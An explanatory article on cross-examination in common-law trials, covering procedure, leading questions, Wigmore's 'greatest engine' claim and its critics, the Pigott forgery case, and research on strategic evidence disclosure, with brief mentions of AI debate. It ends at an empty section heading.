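# Cross-examination and the adversarial testing of testimony

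## How a trial takes and tests testimony

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the side that did not call that witness. It is a standard stage of trials in common-law countries, meaning England and the countries that took their legal tradition from it, such as the United States, Australia and New Zealand. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes the lawyer's two aims as getting the witness to agree with facts that help the lawyer's own case and discrediting whatever the witness has said against it. Lawyers also claim that cross-examination brings out the truth. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that most courts that praise it simply quote John Henry Wigmore, the American evidence scholar who called it the greatest legal engine for discovering truth.

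Psychologists have tested that belief in experiments since the 1980s. The results now matter to some AI researchers too, because they propose to check AI systems through AI debate, in which the systems argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge.

### One witness, from first statement to verdict

Suppose that someone smashes a bakery's window one night and empties the till. Ruth, who lives across the street, tells the police that she saw her neighbour Daniel do it. An officer writes her account down and she signs it. Prosecutors charge Daniel, he pleads not guilty, and some months later Ruth goes to court. (The case is invented.)

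Ruth will probably reread her statement before she testifies. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, wants her to. Its guidance *Speaking to Witnesses at Court*, last updated in October 2024, tells prosecutors to explain why rereading matters and to reassure witnesses that giving evidence is not a "memory game". The prosecutor may tell Ruth in general terms what the defence will be, here mistaken identification, and should warn her that Daniel's lawyer may suggest she is mistaken or lying. Rehearsing her answers is forbidden. Because Ruth will have just read her statement, testimony that matches it is weaker evidence about her memory of the night than it seems.

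Under English rules, a prosecution witness waits outside the courtroom until her turn. She then swears or affirms that she will tell the truth, and the prosecutor begins the direct examination. (English lawyers call this "examination-in-chief" and the testimony given in it "evidence-in-chief".) The questions are mostly open ones, such as "Where were you standing?" and "What did you see?" When the witness is a child, many jurisdictions play a video of an early interview in place of this stage.

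Daniel's lawyer cross-examines next and may ask about the lighting, the distance, and how well Ruth knows Daniel. The lawyer may also try impeachment, an attack on her credibility, for instance by showing that she has a grudge against Daniel or once told the story differently. American federal courts normally limit cross-examination to the subjects of the direct examination and matters that affect credibility. The Supreme Court's draft of this rule would have allowed questions on any relevant matter, but Congress narrowed it to keep trials orderly.

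Suppose Ruth first told the police that she saw "a tall man I didn't know", and names Daniel only in court. Until recently, an American federal jury could usually treat the earlier statement only as a reason to doubt her, not as proof that the burglar was a stranger. For that purpose it was hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of its own content. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet from an association of trial lawyers, explains that the exception for contradictory statements covered only those the witness had made under oath at a formal proceeding. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removed this restriction from December 1, 2026. A federal jury may now choose between Ruth's two versions, provided that she testifies and the lawyers can cross-examine her about the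 earlier one.

The prosecutor may then re-examine Ruth, but only on matters that came up in cross-examination. Re-examination can repair damage to her testimony, but lawyers do not always use it. Zajac and colleagues have read trial transcripts in which a child withdrew an allegation under cross-examination and no re-examination followed. The judge may also ask questions.

After hearing all the evidence, the fact-finder decides what happened. In England, the fact-finder is a jury in the Crown Court, which tries the serious cases, and magistrates in the lower courts. The British government's outline of procedure, *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, describes their task as deciding whether the prosecution has proved its case. Daniel does not have to prove anything. A jury usually gives no reasons for its verdict, so Ruth may never learn whether the jurors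 believed her.

### Who may ask leading questions

A leading question suggests the answer the questioner wants. Daniel's lawyer is allowed to ask Ruth, "You never saw his face, did you?", but the prosecutor is not allowed to ask her, "You saw Daniel's face clearly, didn't you?"

A witness tends to be friendly to the side that called her, and if she just agrees with that side's lawyer, the jury hears the lawyer's account rather than her own. The American federal rule, which Justia's *Rule 611* (2010) reproduces with its drafters' notes, therefore discourages leading questions on direct examination and makes them a matter of right on cross-examination. It allows exceptions on direct examination for undisputed preliminary matters, witnesses who can't remember any more, hostile witnesses, children, and adults who have trouble communicating. According to *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, part of an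 evidence textbook, the law assumes that a witness is less open to suggestion on cross-examination.

The rule has an exception for cases where that assumption fails. If a patient sues a doctor and calls the doctor as a witness, the doctor's own lawyer may cross-examine but may not ask leading questions, because the two are on the same side.

The right to ask leading questions in cross-examination rests on a guess that witnesses resist suggestions from an opponent. This is plausible for a confident adult with a grudge, but much less so for a timid or young witness, who may owe the lawyer no loyalty and still defer to an adult in authority. In the trial transcripts that Zajac and colleagues describe, children complied with cross-examiners' leading questions at high rates.

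Lawyers also ask leading questions to keep control of the conversation, since an open question gives the witness room to say something harmful.

### Four ways for testimony to fail

Ruth's sentence, "I saw Daniel break the window", can be wrong because of a fault in her perception, memory, sincerity or expression. She may have mistaken another man for Daniel, because the street lamp was out and the man wore a jacket like Daniel's. Her memory may have changed, so that after months of talk in the neighbourhood she remembers a half-seen face as Daniel's. She may be lying. Or she may have expressed herself badly when she told the officer that Daniel "was at the window". She meant that he was looking in, but the officer thought she meant that he was breaking it.

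The drafters' note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists three factors rather than four: perception, memory and narration. It treats sincerity as an aspect of those three. This makes sense, since a witness who invents an event has no perception of it to remember or narrate. But a cross-examiner needs to consider sincerity separately, because a lie and an honest error call for different questions.

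Ruth could give the same false testimony against an innocent Daniel either by mistake or by lying. She might have seen a stranger of his build in poor light and sincerely taken him for Daniel, who walks past every night. Or she might have seen nobody and made the story up after years of quarrelling with him over a fence.

Questions about the fence may expose the liar. Questions about details she never prepared may also expose her, since she has to invent answers on the spot and keep them consistent. These questions do little against the honest Ruth, who has no motive to lie and nothing to hide. Jurors who search her face for signs of deceit will find a sincere woman. Patient questions about the lamp, the distance and how many seconds she had to look might help. Even then she may not change her mind, and the lawyer can only give the jury grounds to think she is wrong.

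A third possibility is that Ruth saw Daniel clearly and is right. Daniel's lawyer may ask her all of these questions even then, and usually has no way of knowing which possibility is true.

### Two separate effects

Questioning changes both what the witness says and what the people watching believe. Most of the experiments that Zajac and colleagues review measure only the witness's answers, but a trial ultimately depends on the fact-finder's judgment. The witness's answers and the fact-finder's judgment can change in opposite directions.

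The same review describes a 1988 experiment in which Turtle and Wells found such a split. They showed a film of a simulated child abduction to 8-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults. The next day they asked each person ten questions in the style of direct examination and ten in the style of cross-examination. Every age group was less accurate on the cross-examination questions. Overall, the 8-year-olds got 41% right, the 12-year-olds 65% and the adults 61%, but the age difference was only marginally statistically significant. Turtle and Wells then showed videotapes of the child witnesses to research participants acting as jurors and asked them to work out what had happened in the film. The cross-examination helped these mock jurors more than the direct examination did.

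The split can occur because a juror does not have to accept a witness's last answer. If Ruth gives way only after the sixth repetition of a bullying question, a juror can discount the change and keep her first answer. If she holds firm but admits that she was eighty metres away in the dark, the juror has new information for judging her answer, even though the answer has not changed. Turtle and Wells did not publish their questions in any detail, so nobody can tell how closely the questions resembled a real lawyer's. Their result is good evidence that the split can occur but does not reliably show how often.

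Cross-examination can also make testimony more accurate but the jury's judgment worse. Suppose Ruth is right about Daniel but says on direct examination that the break-in was at eleven. The defence lawyer shows her a phone record, and she agrees that it must have been twenty to twelve. Jurors may now decide she is unreliable and reject the identification along with the time. Several experiments have found that mock jurors take an inconsistency in an adult's account as a sign that the original report was untruthful, and Granhag and Strömwall (2000) found that consistency was the cue people used most often to judge whether an adult witness was lying. Judgment can also suffer when the answers do not change. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* warns that cross-examination can make honest witnesses look hesitant or confused, so that fact-finders reject true evidence.

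Jurors can become more sceptical without getting better at telling accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. Suppose that jurors believe 80 of every 100 accurate witnesses and 60 of every 100 inaccurate ones. If cross-examination lowers those figures to 60 and 40, jurors are harder to convince, but the gap is still 20. If it lowers them to 75 and 30, the gap grows to 45. The claim that cross-examination finds the truth depends on whether it widens this gap.

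### Adversarial and inquisitorial trials

Ruth's trial belongs to an adversarial system, in which the opposing parties gather and present the evidence and question the witnesses, while the judge mostly referees. In an inquisitorial system, the traditional model in much of continental Europe, officials investigate the case and a judge leads the questioning, often after reading the official investigation file, called the dossier. Systems can combine features of both. English judges may question witnesses themselves, and the American federal rule requires the judge to control the questioning so that it serves the search for truth. Italy, traditionally inquisitorial, introduced questioning by the parties in a new criminal code that took effect in 1989.

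### What laboratory studies can and cannot show

Real trials seldom establish who was right, which limits what anyone can learn from their records. Zajac, Gross and Hayne (2003) read transcripts in which children aged 5 to 13 testified about alleged sexual abuse, and found that 75% of the children changed at least one part of their account under cross-examination. The transcripts cannot show whether those changes corrected errors or introduced them.

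Cause is just as hard to establish. Evans, Lee and Lyon (2009) analysed 46 transcripts of child sexual abuse trials and could predict the outcome in 83% of them from the complexity of the cross-examiner's questions. More complex questions were associated with convictions, the opposite of what they expected. Jurors may sympathise with a child who faces confusing questions, or defence lawyers may resort to such questions when the prosecution's case is strong.

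An analogue study avoids both problems by imitating courtroom questioning about an event whose true details the researchers know. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station, interviewed them, and eight months later had an interviewer try to talk each child out of the earlier answers, right and wrong alike. Because they knew which children had tried on handcuffs, they could count changes towards the truth and changes away from it. Researchers can also vary one thing at a time. O'Neill and Zajac (2012) asked some children the original questions again instead of cross-examining them, to separate the effect of the questioning style from the effect of being interviewed twice.

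Zajac and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less realistic than a trial. Their interviewer asked children up to 40 scripted questions about a pleasant outing, in a familiar room at school. Real child witnesses may face hours of questioning about repeated abuse, sometimes after threats, by a lawyer who adapts each question to the last answer. Most of these differences suggest that the laboratory understates the harm of cross-examination. However, the gravity of a real trial might make witnesses more careful, and no ethical experiment can reproduce it. The effect of the interviewer's gentle manner is harder to judge, because it seems kinder than a courtroom, yet legal textbooks recommend gentleness with children on the grounds that it makes them more likely to agree.

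Another limit is that the children in these studies had no motive to lie. In O'Neill and Zajac's experiment, the vast majority were also accurate to begin with, so cross-examination had few errors to correct. This design works well for measuring the damage cross-examination does to honest witnesses, but it provides very little evidence about the benefit lawyers usually have in mind, which is its effect against dishonest ones.

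Mock-juror studies also have limitations. Participants know that their verdicts won't send anyone to prison. Many judge alone after a short recording or a written summary, whereas real jurors deliberate. During deliberation, one juror may remember an answer that the other eleven missed, or a confident juror may persuade the rest to accept a mistake. What a study can measure also depends on the source of the testimony. When mock jurors watch witnesses from an analogue study, researchers can check each judgment against the real event and measure how well jurors discriminate between accurate and inaccurate testimony. If the researchers wrote the trial themselves, there is no real event to check against, so a change in the conviction rate shows only that jurors became more or less ready to believe the witness.

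## The claim that cross-examination is the greatest engine for discovering truth

Wigmore called cross-examination "beyond any doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth" in his 1904 treatise on evidence, which American courts still cite. He was then dean of Northwestern University's law school. Judges seldom quote the surrounding sentences, but Stryker's essay of advice for trial lawyers, *Cross-Examination* (1952), quotes them at length from the treatise's 1940 edition.

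### Wigmore's own reservations

Wigmore opened the passage by conceding that cross-examination often comes with abuse, mishandling and childishness, and that in some ways it may occupy the place that torture held in medieval continental law. He still praised it, writing that a skilful lawyer could do anything with it, and might even "make the truth appear like falsehood", but that "proper control" could remedy the abuse. That control would have to come mainly from the judge, who must tell a searching question from an unfair one without knowing whether the witness is truthful.

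In *Select Cases on the Law of Evidence*, a collection for students, Wigmore (1913) complained that law schools had never systematically studied how evidence persuades a jury, although there was "plenty of science in it". In *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, Lisa Kern Griffin quotes a warning from the same book that cross-examination is "almost equally powerful for the creation of false impressions".

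Wigmore based his claim on professional experience. He wrote that probably no experienced lawyer had ever doubted the power of cross-examination, though laymen, scientists and foreign jurists might find it hard to appreciate. This is weak evidence, because a lawyer who has cross-examined thousands of people has seen many of them give way but has seldom found out which ones had been telling the truth.

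Griffin also reports that Wigmore acknowledged the lack of empirical support for his claim. But in the passage she relies on, from the next section of the treatise, he asked what explains the efficiency of cross-examination and remarked that "upon this we commonly reflect but little". He was admitting that lawyers had not thought much about why it works, not that nobody had shown that it does. Another remark from that section, which Stryker quotes with approval, is more damaging because it implies that cross-examination can lead a jury away from the truth by giving a fact too much weight. Wigmore observed that a fact has more effect when the lawyer draws it out of the witness than when somebody else supplies it later, and that the contrast may "multiply and even exaggerate" its effect.

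### From Raleigh's demand to the defence lawyer

Francis Wellman, a New York trial lawyer whose 1903 manual became a standard work, believed that cross-examination was as old as the history of nations. Epstein rejects this in *Cross-Examination*, a 2009 survey. An accused Roman may have had a right to face the accuser, but perhaps only as part of the investigation, and without anything like a lawyer's questioning.

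In 1603 Sir Walter Raleigh, on trial for treason, demanded that his accuser repeat the charge to his face, and the judges refused. Raleigh was asking for the man's presence. By 1668 an English court had gone further, rejecting an out-of-court statement because the opposing party could not cross-examine the person who had sworn to it. But people on trial for treason or felony in those years had no lawyer to question witnesses for them. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Stryker quotes, thought their own attempts at cross-examination were trifling.

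The legal historian John Langbein dates the change to the 1730s, when judges began to let defence lawyers cross-examine in felony trials. *The Great Engine That Couldn't* (Epstein, 2007) summarises the causes Langbein identifies. Lawyers were taking over more of the work of prosecution. From the late 1600s until 1818, the state paid rewards to people whose evidence convicted felons. It also gave immunity to one gang member for testifying against the others. Rewards and immunity both gave witnesses a reason to lie, and in 1786 a meeting of judges was worried enough about perjury to propose the death penalty for it.

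The new defence lawyers could question witnesses but could not make a speech to the jury. Stephen thought this turned cross-examination into a speech in the form of questions, and that it had stayed that way ever since. A lawyer who could not tell the jurors that a witness was lying for money could still ask him, "You get forty pounds if this man hangs, don't you?"

Courts had earlier relied on the oath and the witness's fear that God would damn a perjurer. According to Langbein, faith then shifted from the oath to the cross-examining lawyer. The oath became even less useful in the nineteenth century, when defendants gained the right to testify at their own trials. Jurors could now hear accuser and accused swear to opposite stories, and needed some other way to choose between them. Langbein calls the contest between two parties a "poor proxy for truth-seeking".

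### How American courts turned praise into a premise

The earliest reported American decision that Epstein found quoting Wigmore's phrase dates from 1908. By January 2007, his database search returned 483 results. More importantly, judges have often used the phrase to justify doing without some other safeguard.

In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981) the Supreme Court cited Wigmore when it held that cross-examination and closing argument were enough to deal with doubtful eyewitness identifications. In *Perry v. Leeke* (1989) it allowed a trial judge to forbid a defendant to talk to his lawyer during a short break before cross-examination. The Court said the adversarial system makes a factual assumption, "simply an empirical predicate," that questioning is more likely to reach the truth when the witness has had no chance to consult a lawyer during such a break. It also endorsed an earlier opinion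 on the importance of cross-examination, which quoted Wigmore's treatise in support.

Lower courts have gone further. In 1996 a Missouri appeals court upheld a refusal to pay for a DNA expert for a defendant who could not afford one, partly because his lawyer could find plenty of questions for the prosecution's expert in law libraries. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that skilful cross-examination usually tests an eyewitness at least as well as a psychologist's evidence about memory would.

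### Six claims in one sentence

Wigmore's sentence bundles together at least six claims, some of which could be true and others false.

1. Cross-examination exposes liars. To test this, researchers need witnesses whom they know to be lying, and a count of how many lies would have come out anyway.
2. It corrects honest error. A mistaken witness would have to move towards the truth, or at least reveal what makes her answer unreliable.
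3. It leaves truthful witnesses unharmed. The claim fails if accurate witnesses abandon correct answers, or keep them but come across as dishonest.
4. It helps fact-finders. They would have to get better at discrimination, since doubting everybody more is no improvement.
5. It does better than the alternatives. These include questioning by a judge, expert evidence, a second laboratory test and fuller disclosure of police records.
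6. Its prospect deters lying. This is the hardest to test, because a liar who stays at home leaves no transcript. The same prospect may keep honest witnesses at home too.

How much each claim matters depends on how many witnesses lie. Wellman thought there was "far less perjury than the inexperienced would believe", and Tigar singles out this remark in *Introduction*, his preface to a reprint of Wellman's manual. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 witnesses 5 are lying, 15 are honestly mistaken and 80 are right, and that cross-examination exposes 3 of the liars, corrects 2 of the mistaken witnesses and wrongly discredits 8 of the accurate ones. It does good in 5 cases and harm in 8, even though it catches most of the liars. If instead 20 are lying, 15 are mistaken and 65 are right, then at the same rates it does good in 14 cases and harm in 6 or 7. A plain count may also be the wrong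 measure for a criminal trial, where believing one false accuser can send an innocent person to prison.

### Epstein: a tool for liars

Epstein had worked as a defence lawyer in cases of mistaken identification, and his 2007 article argues that a tool courts developed against perjury does little against an honest witness who is wrong. Wigmore expected cross-examination to prove untruths and also to bring out qualifying circumstances "as known to the witness". Epstein's main point is that a mistaken eyewitness usually doesn't know the circumstances that matter. People recognise faces of their own race more reliably than others, and a gun can draw a victim's eyes away from the robber's face without the victim noticing. If a lawyer asks a witness whether she is better at identifying people of her own race, she will probably take offence and say no, and if asked about the research, she will probably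 say she hasn't heard of it.

The specialist manuals give no more reason for hope. The psychologist Brian Cutler tells lawyers that the chance of a committed eyewitness recanting is "hardly worth considering". He advises them to establish that viewing conditions were poor but not to ask the witness how these affected her memory, because she will say that she saw well enough. Even this can backfire, since jurors often assume that stress or the sight of a weapon sharpens memory.

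At Ronald Cotton's trial for rape, by Epstein's account, the defence established that the victim had not been wearing her glasses, that the room was almost dark, and that she had at first picked out two men from the police photographs. The jury still convicted Cotton, and DNA evidence later cleared him. Mistaken identification testimony featured in 61 of the first 70 American cases in which DNA tests cleared a convicted person. These cases show that cross-examination can fail against honest error, but not how often it fails, because a list of wrongful convictions omits every trial in which good questions led to an acquittal.

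The history is also less one-sided than Epstein's conclusion. Jeremy Bentham, whom he quotes, recommended cross-examination in 1827 as a protection against "erroneous or mendacious testimony", so lawyers hoped from early on that it would expose mistakes as well as lies. Langbein cites the 1790 trial of Elizabeth Robinson, a suspected shoplifter, as one in which cross-examination shook an identification. Epstein checked the record and found that Robinson admitted being in the shop. The questions were about how clearly the shopkeeper could see her. Epstein is right that identification was not at issue, but perception was, and an honest shopkeeper could have given a useful answer. Cross-examination may therefore help expose honest errors when the witness knows the weak point in her own evidence, such as where she was standing, while Epstein's argument is strongest when she does not know it.

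### Griffin: the ritual and its substance

Griffin criticizes judges for treating the opportunity to ask questions as though it guaranteed the benefits that good questions can bring. A defendant has no right to an artful or successful cross-examination. The defendant does have a right to a competent lawyer, but the standard is so low that almost any attempt at questioning meets it. The witness does not need to remember much either. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a witness who could no longer explain why he had named the defendant.

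Courts restrict some of the questions most likely to matter. In a cocaine case, one defendant testified against another after prosecutors dropped a firearms charge. The judge would not let the defence ask about the 35-year sentence the witness would have faced on that charge, reasoning that the jury could assess his motives without knowing the figure. Money is another obstacle, because a court-appointed lawyer for a poor defendant may earn less than $1,000 for an entire felony trial, which does not pay for much preparation.

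Cross-examination can also make a mistake harder to undo. Gary Dotson was convicted of rape, but his accuser later retracted her account. Prosecutors, the judge and the governor of Illinois discounted the retraction, partly because she had given her original account under cross-examination. In 1989 Dotson became the first prisoner exonerated by DNA evidence.

Griffin wants courts to insist on answers about how an accusation came to be made, and to stop treating cross-examination as a substitute for laboratory data, police records and expert help. She does not want less cross-examination. In her cases, judges invoke cross-examination when they refuse a defendant something else, but that does not establish that faith in it caused the refusals. Courts also have crowded schedules and small budgets, so they might have refused anyway and given a different reason.

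### What cross-examination is for, apart from truth

Stryker opens his essay by saying that the only legitimate purpose of a trial is to find the truth. A few pages later he writes that the lawyer's sole purpose in the courtroom is, or should be, persuasion. Defenders of the adversarial system reconcile these claims by assuming that truth emerges when two persuaders compete. Cross-examination can also be defended on other grounds, which would hold even if that assumption were false.

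One justification for cross-examination is fairness to the accused. Stephen regarded a criminal trial as a substitute for private war, in which a person who may lose his liberty is entitled to fight back. He compared questioning witnesses through a judge, as in France, to fighting by telling a proxy where to strike. On this view, a defendant should be able to challenge an accuser directly even if a neutral official would ask better questions. Langbein's history supports the idea that fairness was part of the purpose from the start, since the judges of the 1730s were partly trying to help defendants who faced increasingly professional prosecutors alone.

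Cross-examination also supplies material for argument. Stryker advises that it may be wiser not to make an honestly mistaken witness admit her error. If Ruth agrees that the street lamp was out and that she watched for four seconds, Daniel's lawyer can stop there and wait until the closing speech, when she can no longer reply, to argue that she was mistaken.

Cross-examination also tests whether the prosecution has proved its case. An honest and accurate witness may prove less than the prosecutor implies. Suppose Ruth saw Daniel at the bakery window but never saw anyone break it. Questions that make this clear don't cast doubt on her honesty or mislead anyone, and they may rightly lead to an acquittal.

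Griffin accepts purposes of this kind, and they are good reasons to keep cross-examination even if it detects lies poorly. But they do not justify a court's decision to deny a defendant an expert on the ground that cross-examination will reveal the truth anyway. That reasoning requires Wigmore's claim to be factually correct.

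## How cross-examination exposes a false account

A lawyer who thinks a witness is lying usually works in three steps, since asking her directly seldom helps. The lawyer gets the witness to commit to a definite statement, closes off the explanations she might use to get out of it, and only then produces something that contradicts it. Griffin, in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, calls this "commit-and-contradict". Her example is the film *A Few Good Men*, in which a colonel insists that nobody would defy his orders. The defence lawyer then asks why, if he had ordered his men not to harm a marine, he also had to transfer that marine for safety. The colonel erupts and confesses, which Griffin notes real witnesses rarely do.

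### Why the contradiction comes last

In the version of the bakery case in which Ruth is lying, she was out that night and made up the sighting because of the quarrel over the fence. Daniel's lawyer has a receipt showing that somebody paid to park Ruth's car at a car park across town ten minutes after the burglary. The lawyer first asks Ruth to confirm that she spent the whole evening at home, then asks whether anyone else used her car that day and whether she could be thinking of a different night. Ruth says no to both, partly because a firm answer makes her sound sure of herself. The lawyer hands her the receipt only after she has ruled out these two innocent explanations for it.

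If the lawyer had begun with the receipt, Ruth could have replied that her son had borrowed the car, and nothing she had said so far would have ruled that out. Wellman (1903), in *The Art of Cross-Examination*, warned that a witness who sees where the questions are leading will invent an explanation before the lawyer can point out the inconsistency. According to *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions*, police interviews carry a similar risk, because a guilty suspect who learns at the outset what the investigator knows can build a story that fits it.

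Some lawyers wait even longer, until their closing speech, to point out a witness's inconsistencies. Tigar thinks that a lawyer who confronts a witness at once may only give him a chance to "weasel and explain". He recalls how Edward Bennett Williams, defending the politician John Connally, took the main prosecution witness through half a dozen inconsistent versions of his dealings with Connally. Many people watching found it boring, but Williams was collecting material for his closing speech.

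The method depends on evidence the witness does not control, such as the receipt. Without such evidence, the lawyer can only ask Ruth to repeat her story, in what Wellman called the "absurd hope" that she will change it, and the jury hears it twice. Experiments support Wellman. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that liars deliberately repeat the same story, so interviewing them again is not enough alone to expose them.

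*What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants, measures the difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations. The difference was negligible across repeated statements (0.05) and small and fragile within a single statement (0.22). It was much larger (1.38) when researchers compared statements with outside evidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would contradict the evidence more than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 84 times in 100. The equivalent figure for repeated statements would be 51 in 100, close to chance.

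A witness's own actions, as well as a document, can contradict his testimony. Wellman describes a labourer who sued a street railway and swore that since the accident he could not lift his arm above his shoulder. The railway's lawyer asked a few sympathetic questions and invited him to show the jury how high he could lift it now. The man raised it, with difficulty, to the shoulder. The lawyer then asked how high he could lift it before the accident, and the man stretched it straight up over his head.

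### Richard Pigott before the Parnell Commission

In 1887 *The Times* of London printed a letter bearing the name of Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the Irish nationalists in Parliament. Five years earlier, assassins had killed two senior officials, Lord Frederick Cavendish and Thomas Burke, in Dublin's Phoenix Park. The letter said that Burke "got no more than his deserts". Parnell called it a forgery, and the government appointed three judges to investigate the newspaper's charges. *The Times* had bought the letter from the secretary of a loyalist association, who had bought it from an Irish journalist named Richard Pigott. Pigott testified that he had got the letter in Paris from an agent of an Irish republican society.

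Parnell's lawyer, Sir Charles Russell, cross-examined Pigott in February 1889. Wellman reprints much of the exchange from the stenographer's minutes, along with descriptions of the scene by Russell's biographer, who plainly admired him.

Russell began by asking Pigott to write some words on a sheet of paper, among them "livelihood", "likelihood" and his own name. As if in afterthought, he added "hesitancy" and told Pigott to use a small "h", as though that were the point. Pigott wrote "hesitency". The same misspelling appeared in one of the letters attributed to Parnell and in a letter Pigott had once sent to Parnell's ally Patrick Egan, who had spotted the match and told Parnell. The attorney general, who appeared for *The Times*, saw so little danger in the sheet that he suggested photographing it.

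Russell then got Pigott to commit to his account. Pigott denied knowing beforehand that *The Times* would publish the letters. He also denied knowing of any grave charges against Parnell until the first article came out on 7 March 1887, and swore to it when Russell pressed him. Russell handed him another letter and asked him to say, without reading it, whether it was his. Pigott said he had no doubt that it was. He had written it to Archbishop Walsh on 4 March, three days before the first article, to say that he had learned of a plan to destroy the influence of Parnell's party.

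Russell read the letter aloud one passage at a time, so that Pigott had to explain each before he heard the next. Pigott could not remember what the plan it mentioned was, then suggested that he had meant the forthcoming articles in *The Times*, which he had just sworn he knew nothing about. Further on, Pigott had promised to show the archbishop how to defeat the plan. Russell asked how anyone could do that if the Parnell letters were genuine. Pigott could not tell him, since the obvious answer was that they were forged. He had also written that he would not try to shield the accused men if he thought them really guilty, although he had testified that he believed the charge. He finally claimed that he must have had "something far more serious" in mind than the letters. When Russell asked what it was and who had told him, when and where, Pigott could not answer.

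The cross-examination ended the next day. Pigott disappeared and sent a confession from Paris. He had traced words from genuine letters of Parnell's against a window-pane and sold the forgery for £605. *The Times* withdrew the letter. When police found Pigott in a Madrid hotel, he shot himself.

It is hard to say how much of this Russell's questions achieved. Egan had noticed the spelling before Pigott testified, and anyone could have read the judges the letter to the archbishop. Pigott might then have said, though, that the man in Paris had tricked him too, by selling him a forgery. Under questioning he swore that he had believed the letters genuine, which left him unable to explain why he had offered to help defeat them. But he did not confess in the witness box, and without the documents Russell would have had very little to use against him.

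### Bias and omission

A grudge like Ruth's is one kind of bias. Wellman lists others, which are a stake in the outcome, an indirect benefit, and a partisanship the witness may not notice. Evidence of bias does not contradict the witness's account. Ruth may admit to the quarrel over the fence and still have seen Daniel break the window, and plenty of truthful accusers dislike the person they accuse. Bias mostly helps jurors decide what to make of a contradiction. If they didn't know about the quarrel, they might think the receipt showed only that Ruth had mixed up two evenings.

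Impeachment by omission uses a detail the witness failed to mention earlier. If Ruth testifies that Daniel was carrying a crowbar, but she left it out of her signed police statement, the lawyer follows the same three steps. Ruth agrees that the crowbar was one of the most striking things she saw. She also agrees that the officer asked her for everything she remembered and that she read the statement before signing it. The lawyer then asks her to show where the crowbar appears in the statement. An omission is weaker than a direct contradiction because the officer wrote the statement and may have left the crowbar out.

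A missing object can cast doubt on a witness's account. Wellman recalled a case in which the owner of a burnt warehouse was suing his insurers, who could find no stock-book to show what he had lost. His bookkeeper described the fire in detail but did not mention the books. On cross-examination he agreed that the office had an iron safe for the account books, that it had survived, and that he was there when it was opened. The lawyer then politely asked him for the stock-book. He said it had not been in the safe because someone had left it out by mistake the night before. Some of the jurors concluded that he was hiding it. They may have been right, but people do leave books out, and the lawyer had nothing to prove otherwise.

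### Susanna and the elders

An examiner who questions two witnesses separately may find that they contradict each other. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders threaten to accuse Susanna, a married woman, of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses, and they testify that they caught her with a young man under a tree in her husband's garden. The assembly condemns her to death. A youth named Daniel then separates the elders and asks each of them which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak, and the people put the elders to death instead.

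Daniel has no document, so he uses each elder's answer to check the other's. If the second elder had heard the first, he would have said "mastic" too. Daniel also has to pick a question they have not prepared for, since they have evidently agreed on the main story. Real liars also agree on a story beforehand. In one study from *Come lie with me*, a series on deception by groups, researchers observed honest and deceptive pairs preparing for an interview. The liars settled on a story and tried to keep it simple and consistent. To the researchers' surprise, the truth-tellers were also concerned with establishing a story.

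Agreement between witnesses proves little, and disagreement may not prove much either. Two honest witnesses might give different names for the same tree if neither knows much about trees. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports a difference in consistency of 0.39 standard deviations between groups of liars and groups of truth-tellers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Separate questioning works best on a detail that a real observer could hardly have missed and that liars would not think to agree on beforehand.

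The English rule that kept Ruth outside the courtroom until she testified serves the same purpose, and researchers have proposed questioning copies of an AI model separately for similar reasons. But the courtroom rule applies only once the trial begins. If a second neighbour also claims to have seen Daniel, she and Ruth have already had months to compare their accounts.

### Experiments on holding evidence back

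Psychologists have tested the order of the steps in police interviews, where they call it the strategic use of evidence. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Some of the trainees had been taught to use the evidence strategically. They judged correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untrained interviewers. Liars also contradicted the evidence more when they faced a trained interviewer, so the training drew out more signs of deceit as well as helping the trainees spot them.

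Later studies mostly support this. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) asked 101 people to play a suspect guilty of theft and convince an interviewer by video that they were innocent. Those who learned of the evidence late contradicted it, and themselves, more than those who learned of it early. Everyone played a guilty suspect, so the experiment doesn't show how innocent people would react. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) covers both groups, and across its studies the guilty contradicted the evidence more than the innocent did. Gradual disclosure, such as Russell's reading of the letter, also drew more contradictions from guilty suspects than early disclosure did. The review found signs that small studies had inflated some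 of these effects.

In experiments, mock suspects play thieves and researchers plant the evidence that interviewers use. Real interviews are less predictable, so *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training officers to adapt the technique rather than follow a protocol. A new way to practise is to interview suspects played by language models. In *Using large language model based AI suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) report preliminary evidence that skills learned this way carry over to mock interviews.

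Trials also differ from these experiments because a defendant who testifies has usually seen the prosecution's evidence and had months to think about it. A prosecutor can therefore rarely surprise him the way an interviewer can on the day of arrest.

### Experiments on children coached to lie

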